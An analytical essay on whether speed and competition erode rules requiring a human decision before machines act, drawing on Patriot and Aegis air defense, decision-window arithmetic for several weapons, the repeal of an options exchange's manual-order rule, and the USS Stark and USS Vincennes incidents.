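# Speed pressure and the erosion of human-in-the-loop requirements in missile defense and trading

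## Human-decision rules and the argument that speed erodes them

The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work around the system, calls the jump between the modes a discontinuity.

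The choice of mode is a trade-off between speed and human thought. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe it as management by consent versus management by exception: waiting for the crew's consent is slower but brings more human thinking to bear than firing by default. Armed forces, stock and options exchanges, and governments with nuclear weapons have all faced some version of this trade-off, and many of them at some point chose to require a human decision. A *human-decision rule* is any law, order, exchange rule or standing practice under which a person must decide before a machine acts. Following such a rule takes time, and faster weapons or faster rivals make delay more harmful. This is the basis for the argument that competition erodes these rules, whatever the people who wrote them intended.

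### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role by its place in a loop, the cycle in which a system detects something, selects a response and carries it out. A person is *in the loop* when the system does not act until that person approves the particular action. The person does not have to steer the weapon after approving its use. German submarine crews in the Second World War fired the Wren torpedo, which ran straight for 400 meters and then homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counts it as an in-the-loop weapon because the crew had picked the ship.

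A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself unless that person stops it in time. Patriot works this way in automatic mode, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defense system, can too. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such defenses in use or in development by 2015. A person is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, was anchored to the seabed, detected submarines by sound, and released a torpedo at a hostile one without further human input.

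Scharre and Horowitz concede that the supervisors of a fast defensive system may be unable to stop a wrong engagement in time and may only be able to shut the system down afterwards. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, defines an operator-supervised system as one whose operators can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon could meet that definition even if nobody had a chance to stop its first shot, which would leave the supervisor out of the loop for that shot.

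Each position also applies to a task, not to a whole machine. A Patriot crew sets identification to manual or automatic and separately sets engagement to semi-automatic or automatic, so people can keep one decision and give up the other.

As an alternative to the loop vocabulary, the directive sorts weapons into semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous ones, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated. "Autonomous" therefore covers both a supervised air defense system and an unsupervised loitering munition, which flies a search pattern and attacks any target it finds of a given class, such as enemy radars. Scharre and Horowitz complained in 2015 that there was no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds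 that people still cannot agree on one. The loop positions avoid much of this disagreement because they depend only on what a person must do, or can still do, when the weapon is about to fire.

*Predelegation* is a decision that a person in authority makes in advance, for a crew or a machine to carry out when stated conditions hold. Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system that the Army briefly deployed in the 1970s, is an example. People authorized the start of an engagement, and in Hawley's account the computer ran it from there. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where much less could be mistaken for a warhead than in the crowded air lower down.

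Predelegation makes it hard to say when a human decision has been removed, because someone always decides at least the software's criteria and when to switch it on. A defender of automatic fire can fairly argue that the decision has only been moved earlier. But the person who authorizes fire in advance judges a class of cases, and nobody then judges the particular aircraft or missile.

A person has *nominal control* when they are present and formally responsible but cannot in practice judge or stop the action. American air and missile defenses have long had to operate under "positive human control", which, according to Hawley, has never been clearly defined. He writes that officials and developers confidently declare that a system meets this requirement even when that means little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

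### Where the rules sit and how they disappear

Some human-decision rules are statutes. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual U.S. defense authorization act, declares it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, but it sets no procedure or penalty. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter provision in its draft of the next authorization act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting. Senator Slotkin's office, in its summary of another bill of that year, the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), argues for such bans on the ground that militaries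 must specify which decisions stay human "regardless of the merits" of AI decision-making. A rule justified this way would apply even where a machine decided faster and better.

Directives rank below statutes, and a department can rewrite its own. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2023 version kept the phrase. As Work (2021) points out in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, the phrase does not require a person in or on the loop, though many readers think it does. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, describes the directive as a set of broad policies plus a process by which senior officials approve or reject new uses of autonomy, including full autonomy. The Senate draft would make the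 phrase more specific by requiring systems to allow for human supervision, include some means of intervention or termination, have fail-safes for manual control, and keep records of how they selected their targets.

A rule can also appear in the manuals and guidance that crews use to train on a particular weapon. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its tactical guidance told crews not to use the system's automatic mode. Rules of engagement, the orders that set who may use force and when, can change even faster. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force, which had operational control of the units, barred them from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense.

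Rule 717(f) of the International Securities Exchange (ISE), an American options market, barred members from entering orders that a computer had created and sent without "manual input", such as typing the terms into an order screen or selecting a displayed order by hand. The rule's text appears in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2005), a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. By 2005 the rule made exceptions for orders that improved on the best price then available on the exchange, orders that would lapse unless filled at once, and market orders, which accept whatever price is on offer.

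Public records document the erosion of Rule 717(f). In August 2004, the exchange amended the rule to allow market orders and certain other orders that could trade immediately. On March 16, 2005, it filed to delete the rest, arguing that the restriction was unnecessary and that two competitors, the Chicago Board Options Exchange and the Philadelphia Stock Exchange, had already eliminated theirs. The SEC waived the usual 30-day wait. On April 1, the exchange told members in a circular, ISE's *Elimination of Rule 717(f) (Electronic Orders)* (2005), that no restrictions on such orders remained.

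If Hawley is right, "positive human control" remained the written rule while the person at the console stopped deciding anything. *Erosion* here means the loss of either the written rule or the practice it requires. Erosion in practice is much harder to date because it produces no filing, and an outsider who reads only the rule can miss it entirely. A *restraint* is anything that slows, stops or reverses erosion, such as the Air Force's 2003 order.

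### The argument in six premises

The claim that speed erodes human-decision rules breaks down into six premises.

1. Faster weapons and faster rivals shrink the decision window below what a person needs.
2. Whoever keeps the human decision pays for it.
3. Authority to act therefore passes to the machine.
4. The people left to supervise the machine cannot really do so.
5. Exceptions made for urgent cases widen.
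6. No competitor can restore the human decision alone.

The conclusion is that human-decision rules predictably erode under competition. This allows for some rules to survive, but it implies that someone could have forecast the tendency from the speed and the rivalry, without knowing the people or accidents involved. A field where decision time is short and rivals are real, but humans still make the decision in practice, would cast doubt on the conclusion even before anyone worked out which premise was false.

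The *decision window* is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which acting still helps, so it is always shorter than the threat's flight. The MIT slides give flight times of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile, the Al Hussein, and three to four for another, the Al Samoud. Detecting the missile and getting an interceptor to it take up part of that time. For the fastest defensive cases, Scharre and Horowitz assert the first premise outright, that people could not physically approve each engagement and still defend effectively. But the premise depends on both the time available and the time a person needs, and either can change. Earlier warning would lengthen the window, and better software might shorten the time a person needs. Work, for one, expects machines that fuse and process data to relieve overloaded commanders. The premise would also be weaker if crews turned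 out to have had enough time in cases where the machine fired anyway, because speed could not explain those cases.

The loss in the second premise may be a sunk ship, a missed trade or a customer who moves to another exchange. Evidence against the premise would be competitors who kept the human decision and lost nothing, or who lost less than their automated rivals lost through automatic mistakes. Such comparisons are hard to make because the loss is often a risk that never materializes. Hawley judged that the 2003 order in effect took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often leave too little time for case-by-case approval. But there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at in that campaign, so the order's effect on missile defense was never tested.

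The third premise is that authority moves to machines *because* keeping it with people is a disadvantage. It can be challenged in two ways. One is to find institutions that recognized the disadvantage and accepted it. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small munition that could fly as far as 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers to destroy. According to Work, it never fielded the weapon because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high. A data link could have let a person decide whether the weapon should continue, but it would have added expense and new vulnerabilities. The other way is to show that authority moved for reasons unrelated to speed. Hawley reports that Patriot had an automatic mode partly because engineers could reuse the logic from Safeguard, and partly because the Army could imagine Cold War situations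 that might call for it. If the availability of existing software explains the transfers as well as speed does, the premise's causal claim is not justified.

Hawley writes that people are very poor at staying alert through long uneventful stretches and at keeping the broad picture of events they need to intervene soundly. Evidence that crews regularly catch and stop wrong engagements under realistic time pressure would count against the fourth premise. The main question is whether this weakness can be fixed. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, which suggests that training is the remedy, but he doubts whether anyone knows what adequate training for such a job would be. If training or better design can fix the weakness, the premise describes neglect. Otherwise it describes a human limit that affects every rule requiring only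 a person on the loop.

The fifth premise concerns exemptions like the one in the 2023 directive. The directive requires three senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks." (A saturation attack uses more weapons at once than a crew can handle one by one.) The exemption removes the senior review but keeps the requirement of human judgment. If the argument is right, such exemptions will widen to cover more threats, kinds of target and places, just as the exceptions to Rule 717(f) widened before the rule disappeared. An exemption that still had its original boundaries decades later would be evidence against the argument, even if crews used it far more often.

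The sixth premise is that the competitor who slows down first loses to the rest, even though all of them might prefer a slower contest. A competitor that restored the human decision by itself and kept it while its rivals stayed fast would refute this. A regulator that imposed the same pause on all traders at once would not, because the premise is only about acting alone. The Air Force's hold on Patriot's firing authority, which was still in place in similar form when Hawley wrote in 2017, is roughly the kind of evidence that would count against the premise. Its strength depends on how often American batteries faced fast missiles in the meantime. The Senate draft would be a further test if it became law, because it would bind the United States without requiring other countries to act first. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

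## How much time is left for a human decision

Simple arithmetic can test the first premise, that the decision window shrinks below what a person needs. For a weapon already in flight, the formula is:

decision window = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ closing speed − system reaction time

Detection range is the distance at which the defender's sensors first pick up an incoming weapon, and minimum intercept range is the closest point at which destroying it still helps. Dividing the distance between the two by the closing speed gives the total time available. The defensive system needs some of this time to confirm the track, calculate an aim point, launch an interceptor and get it to the weapon. The rest is available for a human decision. If the system's steps alone take longer than the total, even a fully automatic defense would be too late.

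### The radar horizon

The curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies low over the sea until it comes above the ship's radar horizon. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, a thesis on defending destroyers, gives the distance in kilometers as

radar horizon = 4.124 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in meters. For a radar 17 meters above the water and a missile at 3 meters, this comes to 4.124 × (4.12 + 1.73), or 24.1 kilometers. Flying lower helps the attacker only up to a point, since even a missile that touched the waves would come into view at 17 kilometers.

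The horizon is an upper limit on detection range, and a radar may not pick up a small missile until it is closer. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Ousborne warned that this was likely near a coast, where land echoes clutter the radar picture.

### Five weapons

The Exocet, a French anti-ship missile, flies at Mach 0.9, or about 306 meters per second. The fastest version of the Russian Sunburn flies at Mach 3, or about 1,020 meters per second. In Smith's analysis, both attack at a height of 3 meters. The ship's short-range defensive missile cannot hit anything closer than 1.5 kilometers, and Smith assumes that the ship needs ten seconds between shots. The calculation below uses those ten seconds as the system's reaction time.

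*Golden Dome* (Lamb, 2026), an assessment of the planned American missile shield, gives speeds of about 1 kilometer per second for rockets that reach 70 kilometers and about 3 kilometers per second for medium-range missiles. Short-range ballistic missiles fly at speeds between these two. The example assumes a speed of 2 kilometers per second, detection at 100 kilometers and a last useful intercept at 10 kilometers.

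A mortar round is much slower but starts much closer. If it averages 200 meters per second, radar picks it up with 3.5 kilometers left to fly, and a gun has to hit it at least 500 meters out, there are 15 seconds between detection and the last chance to hit it. The Army news report *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012) says that mortars and rockets in Iraq and Afghanistan gave soldiers "just seconds" to take cover, which is at least consistent with this estimate.

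The last weapon is the RPG-7, a Soviet shoulder-fired antitank weapon, fired from 200 meters. According to TRADOC's *Soviet RPG-7 Antitank Grenade Launcher* (1976), a US Army training bulletin, the grenade leaves the launcher at 117 meters per second, and after about 11 meters a rocket boosts it to at most 294. It needs at least 0.74 seconds to cover 200 meters. An operator's manual quoted in Jungle Snafus' *RPG-7s, LAWs, Molotov Cocktails, and Antitank Hand Grenades* gives a flight time of 1.3 seconds to 300 meters. The last 100 meters must take at least a third of a second, so the first 200 take at most 0.96. The table is based on the generous assumption that the defensive system needs no time and can stop the grenade at the hull.

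| Weapon | Speed (m/s) | Detected at | Last useful intercept | System reaction time | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exocet, subsonic sea-skimmer | 306 | 24.1 km | 1.5 km | 10 s | 64 s |
| Sunburn, supersonic sea-skimmer | 1,020 | 24.1 km | 1.5 km | 10 s | 12 s |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 2,000 | 100 km | 10 km | 10 s | 35 s |
| Mortar round | 200 | 3.5 km | 0.5 km | 5 s | 10 s |
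| RPG-7 grenade from 200 m | up to 294 | 0.2 km | 0 | 0 | 0.7–1.0 s |

The Sunburn is a little over three times as fast as the Exocet but leaves less than a fifth as much time to decide, because the system takes ten seconds regardless of the missile's speed. The ballistic missile is the fastest of the five but leaves more time than the Sunburn or the mortar round, because radar can detect it from much farther away.

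### How much time a person needs

Pressing a button as soon as something appears is about the simplest deliberate response there is. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 adults did this each time a bull's-eye flashed on a screen. Their reaction time averaged 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting equipment delays.

Someone deciding whether to fire also has to identify the object. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice reaction time task* (2015) reports a companion experiment by the same team, in which 1,466 adults pressed one mouse button for a blue letter P and the other for an orange P or an F of either color. They took 550 milliseconds on average and got about 93.5 percent right. They took nearly 50 milliseconds longer to respond to an orange P or a blue F, which share a shape or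 color with the blue P, than to an orange F, which shares neither.

These people had practiced, knew the only two possible answers and risked nothing by being wrong. Half a second is therefore a minimum for identifying something and choosing a response. Judging an ambiguous radar track takes longer, and button-pressing experiments cannot show how much longer.

Even this minimum leaves too little time for a human to approve firing at the grenade. Approval would use up more than half of the flight time before the defense acts, which is why active protection systems on armored vehicles fire by themselves.

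It is much less clear for the other four. Twelve seconds is about 22 times the laboratory figure, and 64 seconds is more than 100 times. Crews do make decisions in times this short. In early 2024, when Houthi forces in Yemen were firing on ships in the Red Sea, American destroyer crews often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*. Task & Purpose reports that the crew of one of the destroyers, USS Carney, detected a missile and decided how to engage it "within literal seconds". Kenney reports that a human operator also certified the target for the Army's anti-mortar gun system.

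None of this shows that the decisions were good. A person with ten seconds and a machine's recommendation may do little more than agree with it. The time needed depends heavily on what else the object could be. Little besides a missile flies just above the waves at Mach 3, but Ousborne describes coastal waters full of airliners and merchant ships, where operators struggle to tell hostile from neutral. The time for a decision can also start before the missile is launched, if the crew has noticed the aircraft carrying it. The crew of USS Stark, an American frigate hit by two Exocet missiles in 1987, had been tracking the attacking aircraft for minutes.

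### Four sources of speed pressure

People who say that events have become too fast for a human decision may mean any of four things. One is time of flight, which the table shows.

The number of targets also reduces the time available for each decision. If eight Exocets arrive together, a crew that handles them one by one has eight seconds for each. Ousborne reports that French and Swedish manufacturers advertised missiles that could adjust their thrust or route to arrive almost simultaneously. Automating the order to fire only partly solves this, because a ship can guide only a limited number of interceptors at once.

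In trading, the time available for a decision depends on the fastest competitor, because a trader can buy at a displayed price only until someone else takes it. Competition has cut trading firms' response times to microseconds, far below any human reaction time, and each firm's gain in speed leaves the others less time to act.

Finally, an organization may want to use fewer people, or people with less training. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), a Navy article, praises Aegis for automation that "minimizes operator dependency". The stated purpose is a quick response, but a navy short of skilled operators would want the same feature even against slow targets. If an organization removed the human decision for this reason, slower missiles would not lead it to restore that decision.

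Time pressure is competitive in the strict sense only when it comes from a rival who acts sooner. A ship's crew has the same 12 seconds against a Sunburn missile no matter how fast other ships' crews decide.

This matters for the argument because a window set by physics has a single threshold below which a human-decision rule stops working. Below about a second, nobody can approve the shot, so a faster grenade doesn't reduce human control any further. If the window is a minute, the rule can survive for as long as the missiles and radars stay the same. In a race, today's window is a poor guide to next year's, and a rule that is workable now may soon not be. The sixth premise, that no competitor can restore the human decision alone, also depends on there being a race. A navy that gains time with a better radar can give that time to its crews without its rivals' agreement.

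Physical windows can shrink too, because weapons designers respond to defenses. In 1993 Ousborne expected missiles to fly faster and lower and to arrive together. But 15 of the 19 missile versions that Smith collected 17 years later still flew slower than sound. Smith's sample covers types of missile, not the number in service, but it suggests that the window at sea shrinks in occasional steps, when someone fields a new kind of missile. More speed also does not always mean less time. The US Navy has since tested Aegis against hypersonic missiles, which exceed Mach 5. If one flew high enough for the ship's radar to see it at the maximum of 167 kilometers that Smith gives, the same formula would leave nearly a minute and a half.

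The clearest case of a possible race in Lamb's assessment concerns shooting down an intercontinental missile while its engines are still burning. Lamb allows 30 seconds to detect the launch, 15 to compute a trajectory and 30 to determine whether it is an attack. The interceptors then need another 45 to 75 seconds, for a total of 120 to 150. North Korea's Hwasong-18 has to burn for 158 seconds to reach Seattle, so the defense would barely have time. Lamb expects rivals to respond with faster-burning missiles and cites the Midgetman, an American design from the 1980s that burned for only 60 seconds. Its engines would stop 15 seconds before the defender had determined whether the launch was an attack. Lamb is a firm critic of such defenses and is predicting how rivals would respond, but the Midgetman's burn time shows that faster-burning missiles are technically realistic.

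### How the window can grow again

The defender can also gain time by changing any term in the formula. Raising the radar from 17 to 34 meters above the water extends the horizon for a sea-skimming missile from 24.1 to 31.2 kilometers and lengthens the window against a Sunburn from 12 to 19 seconds. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters has a horizon of 233 kilometers, well beyond the Sunburn's range, which Smith gives as 100 kilometers. If that radar detected the missile at launch and the warning were passed on immediately, the crew would have 87 seconds.

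Infrared sensors also help, because a supersonic missile is hot. Ousborne calculated that a sensor mounted high on a ship's mast could, in some conditions, detect such a missile at nearly twice the range of the surveillance radars of the day. The estimate was an engineering projection from a laboratory that was helping the Navy plan the upgrade.

Earlier detection gains the most time against ballistic missiles, which a satellite can detect at launch. The Al Hussein, an Iraqi ballistic missile, has a flight time of at least six minutes. If detecting the launch takes 30 seconds, as in Lamb's timetable, the system needs ten seconds, and the last possible intercept is 10 kilometers out, people have more than five minutes to decide. They have only 35 seconds if a radar first detects such a missile at 100 kilometers. Early warning from a satellite may not show exactly where the missile will land,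 but it gives people time to prepare the decision.

Defenders can also leave more time for a person to decide by making their own automated equipment faster. The older Sea Sparrow, a ship's defensive missile, averaged 350 meters per second according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), so it took more than four seconds to reach a target 1.5 kilometers away. The later missile in Smith's model covers that distance in less than 1.5 seconds.

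A person may not get the extra time to decide, because a commander can also use it for more shots. The formula gives the time until the last useful shot, and most commanders would want more than one. Against a single Exocet, with Smith's Mach 3.5 interceptor and a ten-second wait before each launch, a ship that fires as soon as it can gets four attempts before the missile is too close. If a person first takes 40 seconds to decide, the ship gets only two.

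Ousborne's plan for the fleet combined faster sensors with more automation and had operators manage the system through "preestablished doctrine" instead of trying to react in real time, which is predelegation. Sea Sparrow's fire control was already automatic and, according to the National Academies, "manned only to intervene", which puts its crew on the loop. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School study, recommends varying the degree of automation with the situation. Operators would weigh their options when there is time, and the system would take over more of the decision when there is very little. A navy that followed this advice would have to hand decisions back to its crews whenever better sensors gave them the time.

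## USS Stark and USS Vincennes: the cost of waiting and the cost of firing

The second premise is that whoever keeps a human in the decision is worse off for it. Two incidents involving American warships in the Persian Gulf provide a test. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi pilot hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 of its crew. The ship never fired a shot. On July 3, 1988, the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes fired at an airliner that his crew had told him was an Iranian fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. On both ships, a person had to decide whether to fire, so the cases compare waiting with firing and are only indirect evidence of whether a machine would have done better.

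Iran and Iraq were at war, and each was attacking merchant ships to hurt the other. The United States regarded Iraq as almost an ally and Iran as a likely attacker.

### The attack on the Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack. His June 1987 report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with his opinions blacked out, gives a minute-by-minute account of the evening. An American radar plane had been tracking the Iraqi Mirage fighter for about an hour and passing its position to ships in the area. At about 20:15, Captain Glenn Brindel stopped in the Stark's combat information center, where the crew tracked contacts and controlled weapons. He told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to keep a close eye on the Mirage. Brindel then went to the bridge and, shortly before 21:00, to his cabin.

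The Stark's own radar picked up the Mirage at 20:58, when it was 70 miles out, according to an analysis in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. At 21:02 a radar operator told Moncrief that the aircraft would pass within four nautical miles of the ship. A minute later, when it was 43 nautical miles away, the operator asked permission to radio the standard warning, and Moncrief said, "No, wait."

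At 21:05 the Mirage turned toward the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody in the room noticed. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had come in a minute earlier on administrative business, seen that Moncrief was busy, and waited near the chart table.

The pilot launched the first Exocet at about 21:07. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew at first took for something on the surface. In the same minute, Moncrief spotted the turn on the radar. He had an ensign call the captain's cabin, where no one answered, and then the bridge, also without success. The ensign then went to take over the weapons control console, but the executive officer was sitting there and had to get up first.

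At 21:08 the pilot launched the second missile. The Stark's crew was only then radioing its first warnings to the aircraft, and a technician left to arm the launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar. At 21:09 a lookout reported an inbound missile, but the report never reached Moncrief. The first Exocet hit that same minute and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

The weapons control console had been empty until those last two minutes. The technician who ran a fire-control radar and the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for destroying missiles close to the ship, had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 without telling Moncrief and had not returned. The Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout the attack, and according to Sharp, nobody even switched it to manual.

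### The case against waiting

The case that hesitation killed the 37 sailors starts with the missile's range. Sharp gives the Exocet a nominal range of 38 nautical miles, and the Mirage came that close at about 21:04. From then on the pilot could have fired at any moment, and only a launch would have proved that he intended to. He fired from 22.5 nautical miles, according to *Proceedings*. At the speed used in the calculations above, the missile needed about two and a quarter minutes to reach the ship. Moncrief gave his first defensive orders only in the minute of the launch. A crew that waits for proof that an aircraft armed like this is hostile will have very little time left to respond.

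The crew also gained very little by waiting. The warning that Moncrief held back at 21:03 would have taken only a few seconds of radio time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the pilot ostensibly mistook the Stark for an Iranian vessel, so a warning might have prevented the attack.

A defender of automatic fire can add that the crew's inattention does not excuse the human-decision rule. *Proceedings* counts 330 Iraqi missions of this kind in the previous nine months, none of which had hit an American warship. If a crew's attention predictably lapses after so many harmless flights, the lapses are a drawback of the rule. A gun in automatic mode could have fired without anyone first concluding that an Iraqi aircraft was dangerous.

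### Whether a human-decision rule was the cause

This is a good argument against relying on tired or complacent crews, but it explains less well what went wrong on the Stark, because the crew had time and did not use it. They tracked the Mirage for 11 minutes, and six minutes passed between the refused warning and the first impact.

The rules of engagement did not require them to wait during that time. The orders in force told captains to take all possible measures to protect their ships and laid out a sequence of radio warnings and further steps. They also stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." In an opinion quoted in *Proceedings*, Sharp judged these rules sufficient for the Stark to defend itself without taking the first hit.

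Three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi Mirage approached another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz. When it was 39 miles away, the crew asked it to identify itself. While they waited for a reply, they prepared to fire, as the rules allowed. They turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could be aimed at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher, and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward the Coontz, so nobody knows whether its crew would have stopped an Exocet. But they lost nothing by leaving the decision to fire to a person, and they were ready well before the point in the approach at which the Stark's crew began to react.

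The main difference was what the Stark's crew believed. Moncrief expected the Mirage to fly past, and the watch had organized to collect data for a report that ships had to file after warning an aircraft. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the crew detected the Mirage's radar but judged that it was searching, not aiming a weapon. Brindel also thought the ship was at a higher level of readiness than Moncrief did.

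*Proceedings* does find some pressure to hold back. Shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft would have been a serious embarrassment, and the article suggests that the briefings may have encouraged general restraint, even though captains had the authority to act. If so, relying on a human decision had a hidden drawback, since people anticipate blame. But fear of shooting down a friendly aircraft can't explain why the crew didn't notice the turn, or why nobody was at the weapons console.

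Three days after the attack, Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the Phalanx was normally in manual, which left the decision to fire to a person, because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that he would have been derelict to leave it in automatic among so many friendly aircraft. Industry sources questioned Brindel's reasoning in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, and other sources in that article said that even in manual the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm in time.

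Brindel had a sensible reason for keeping a person in the loop, but it doesn't explain why the gun didn't fire that night. He said the crew was switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, whereas Sharp found that it had never left stand-by. If the crew had followed Brindel's practice, the gun would have been in manual with someone at its controls.

Automatic mode might not have saved the ship either. *Proceedings* says the Phalanx "might have" stopped both missiles if the crew had put it in automatic and also turned the ship. The missiles came from 30 degrees left of the bow, near the edge of the gun's arc of coverage and possibly in its blind zone. Sharp found that the Stark held the same course from first detection until the second impact.

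The gun had intermittently failed one of its operating tests, a fault investigators later traced to a badly connected wire. The crew had not fired it since March 22 and was overdue for a calibration firing. *Proceedings* found no evidence that it was out of order, but nobody can say with confidence that it would have hit two Exocets from that angle.

A crew that didn't see a threat also had no reason to put the gun in automatic. The only alternative was to leave it in automatic all the time, in a gulf full of friendly and civilian aircraft, which is the risk Brindel said he was avoiding. The Stark is therefore good evidence that failing to decide can be lethal, but much weaker evidence that a crew endangers itself by keeping the decision to fire when it is at its posts and watching.

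### Rules and careers after the attack

A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. According to *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the Navy reprimanded them instead, and both left the service. Brindel had to retire at the lower rank of commander, which would cost him about $100,000 in retirement pay over his expected lifetime. Although the charges concerned the ship's readiness, other captains could easily have seen the discipline as simply punishment for holding fire. Brindel complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Didn't Go 'High Enough'* that the Navy had blamed him without scrutinizing his superiors.

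The rules of engagement changed too. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the revision clarified commanders' authority to protect their ships once someone showed hostile intent, and emphasized that they did not have to be shot at before responding. In September 1987 the United States also issued an updated notice asking pilots in the region to listen on the emergency frequencies. Aircraft that failed to answer, or flew in a threatening way, could be at risk from American defenses.

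The revision changed the emphasis of the orders more than their principle, since the sentence about not absorbing a first attack was already there before the Stark and was still there in 1988. The same people still made the decisions, but they were told they could act on less evidence. This matters for the third premise, that authority passes to the machine when keeping it with people leads to losses. After the Stark, the Navy responded to the danger of waiting by telling its captains to wait less, and it did not hand any decision to a machine.

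The Navy also spent money on making hits less deadly. A second article from the U.S. Naval Institute reports that Congress provided $64 million in emergency funds for damage-control gear and that the number of breathing devices on ships tripled. When an Iranian mine damaged the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts in 1988, members of its crew partly credited the Stark's lessons with saving their ship. Better damage control reduces the harm from a late decision while leaving that decision with the crew.

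### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated the shootdown, had the ship's Aegis tapes, which recorded radar data and many of the crew's button presses, so he could compare what the crew said with what the system had shown them. The American military was investigating itself, which is a reason for caution about his report's conclusions on blame. The report's account of the airliner's flight is more reliable, because witnesses on another ship supported the tapes.

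On the morning of July 3, the Vincennes's helicopter crew reported fire from Iranian gunboats. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery approached the boats and opened fire at 06:43 Greenwich time. The Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters, but the admiral who gave permission to fire did not know this, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. At 06:47, Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. The flight was 27 minutes late and heading toward the Vincennes.

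Aircraft identify themselves by answering a radio query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, while Mode II codes are for military aircraft. The airliner answered with Mode III code 6760 for the whole flight. The table compares what the ship's system recorded with what its crew members reported at the time or later recalled.

| Greenwich time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded by the system | Reported or recalled by the crew |
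|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet, Mode III | "Unknown, assumed enemy"; several recalled hearing "F-14" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, Mode III only | Mode II code 1100, a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:52 | 25 | 8,400 feet, climbing | One operator recalled 12,000 feet, then a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Altitude reports to the captain still correct |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots, climbing | One operator recalled 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |

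The Mode II code probably came from another aircraft. The operator who reported it had selected the airliner on the display but left the receiver's range setting near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The main Aegis system never linked the code to the airliner.

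The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The petty officer kept announcing that the aircraft was descending while his console showed its altitude rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which a person who is already convinced of something unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer mixed up range and altitude, or read out falling ranges that others heard as altitudes. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the readout on his own console.

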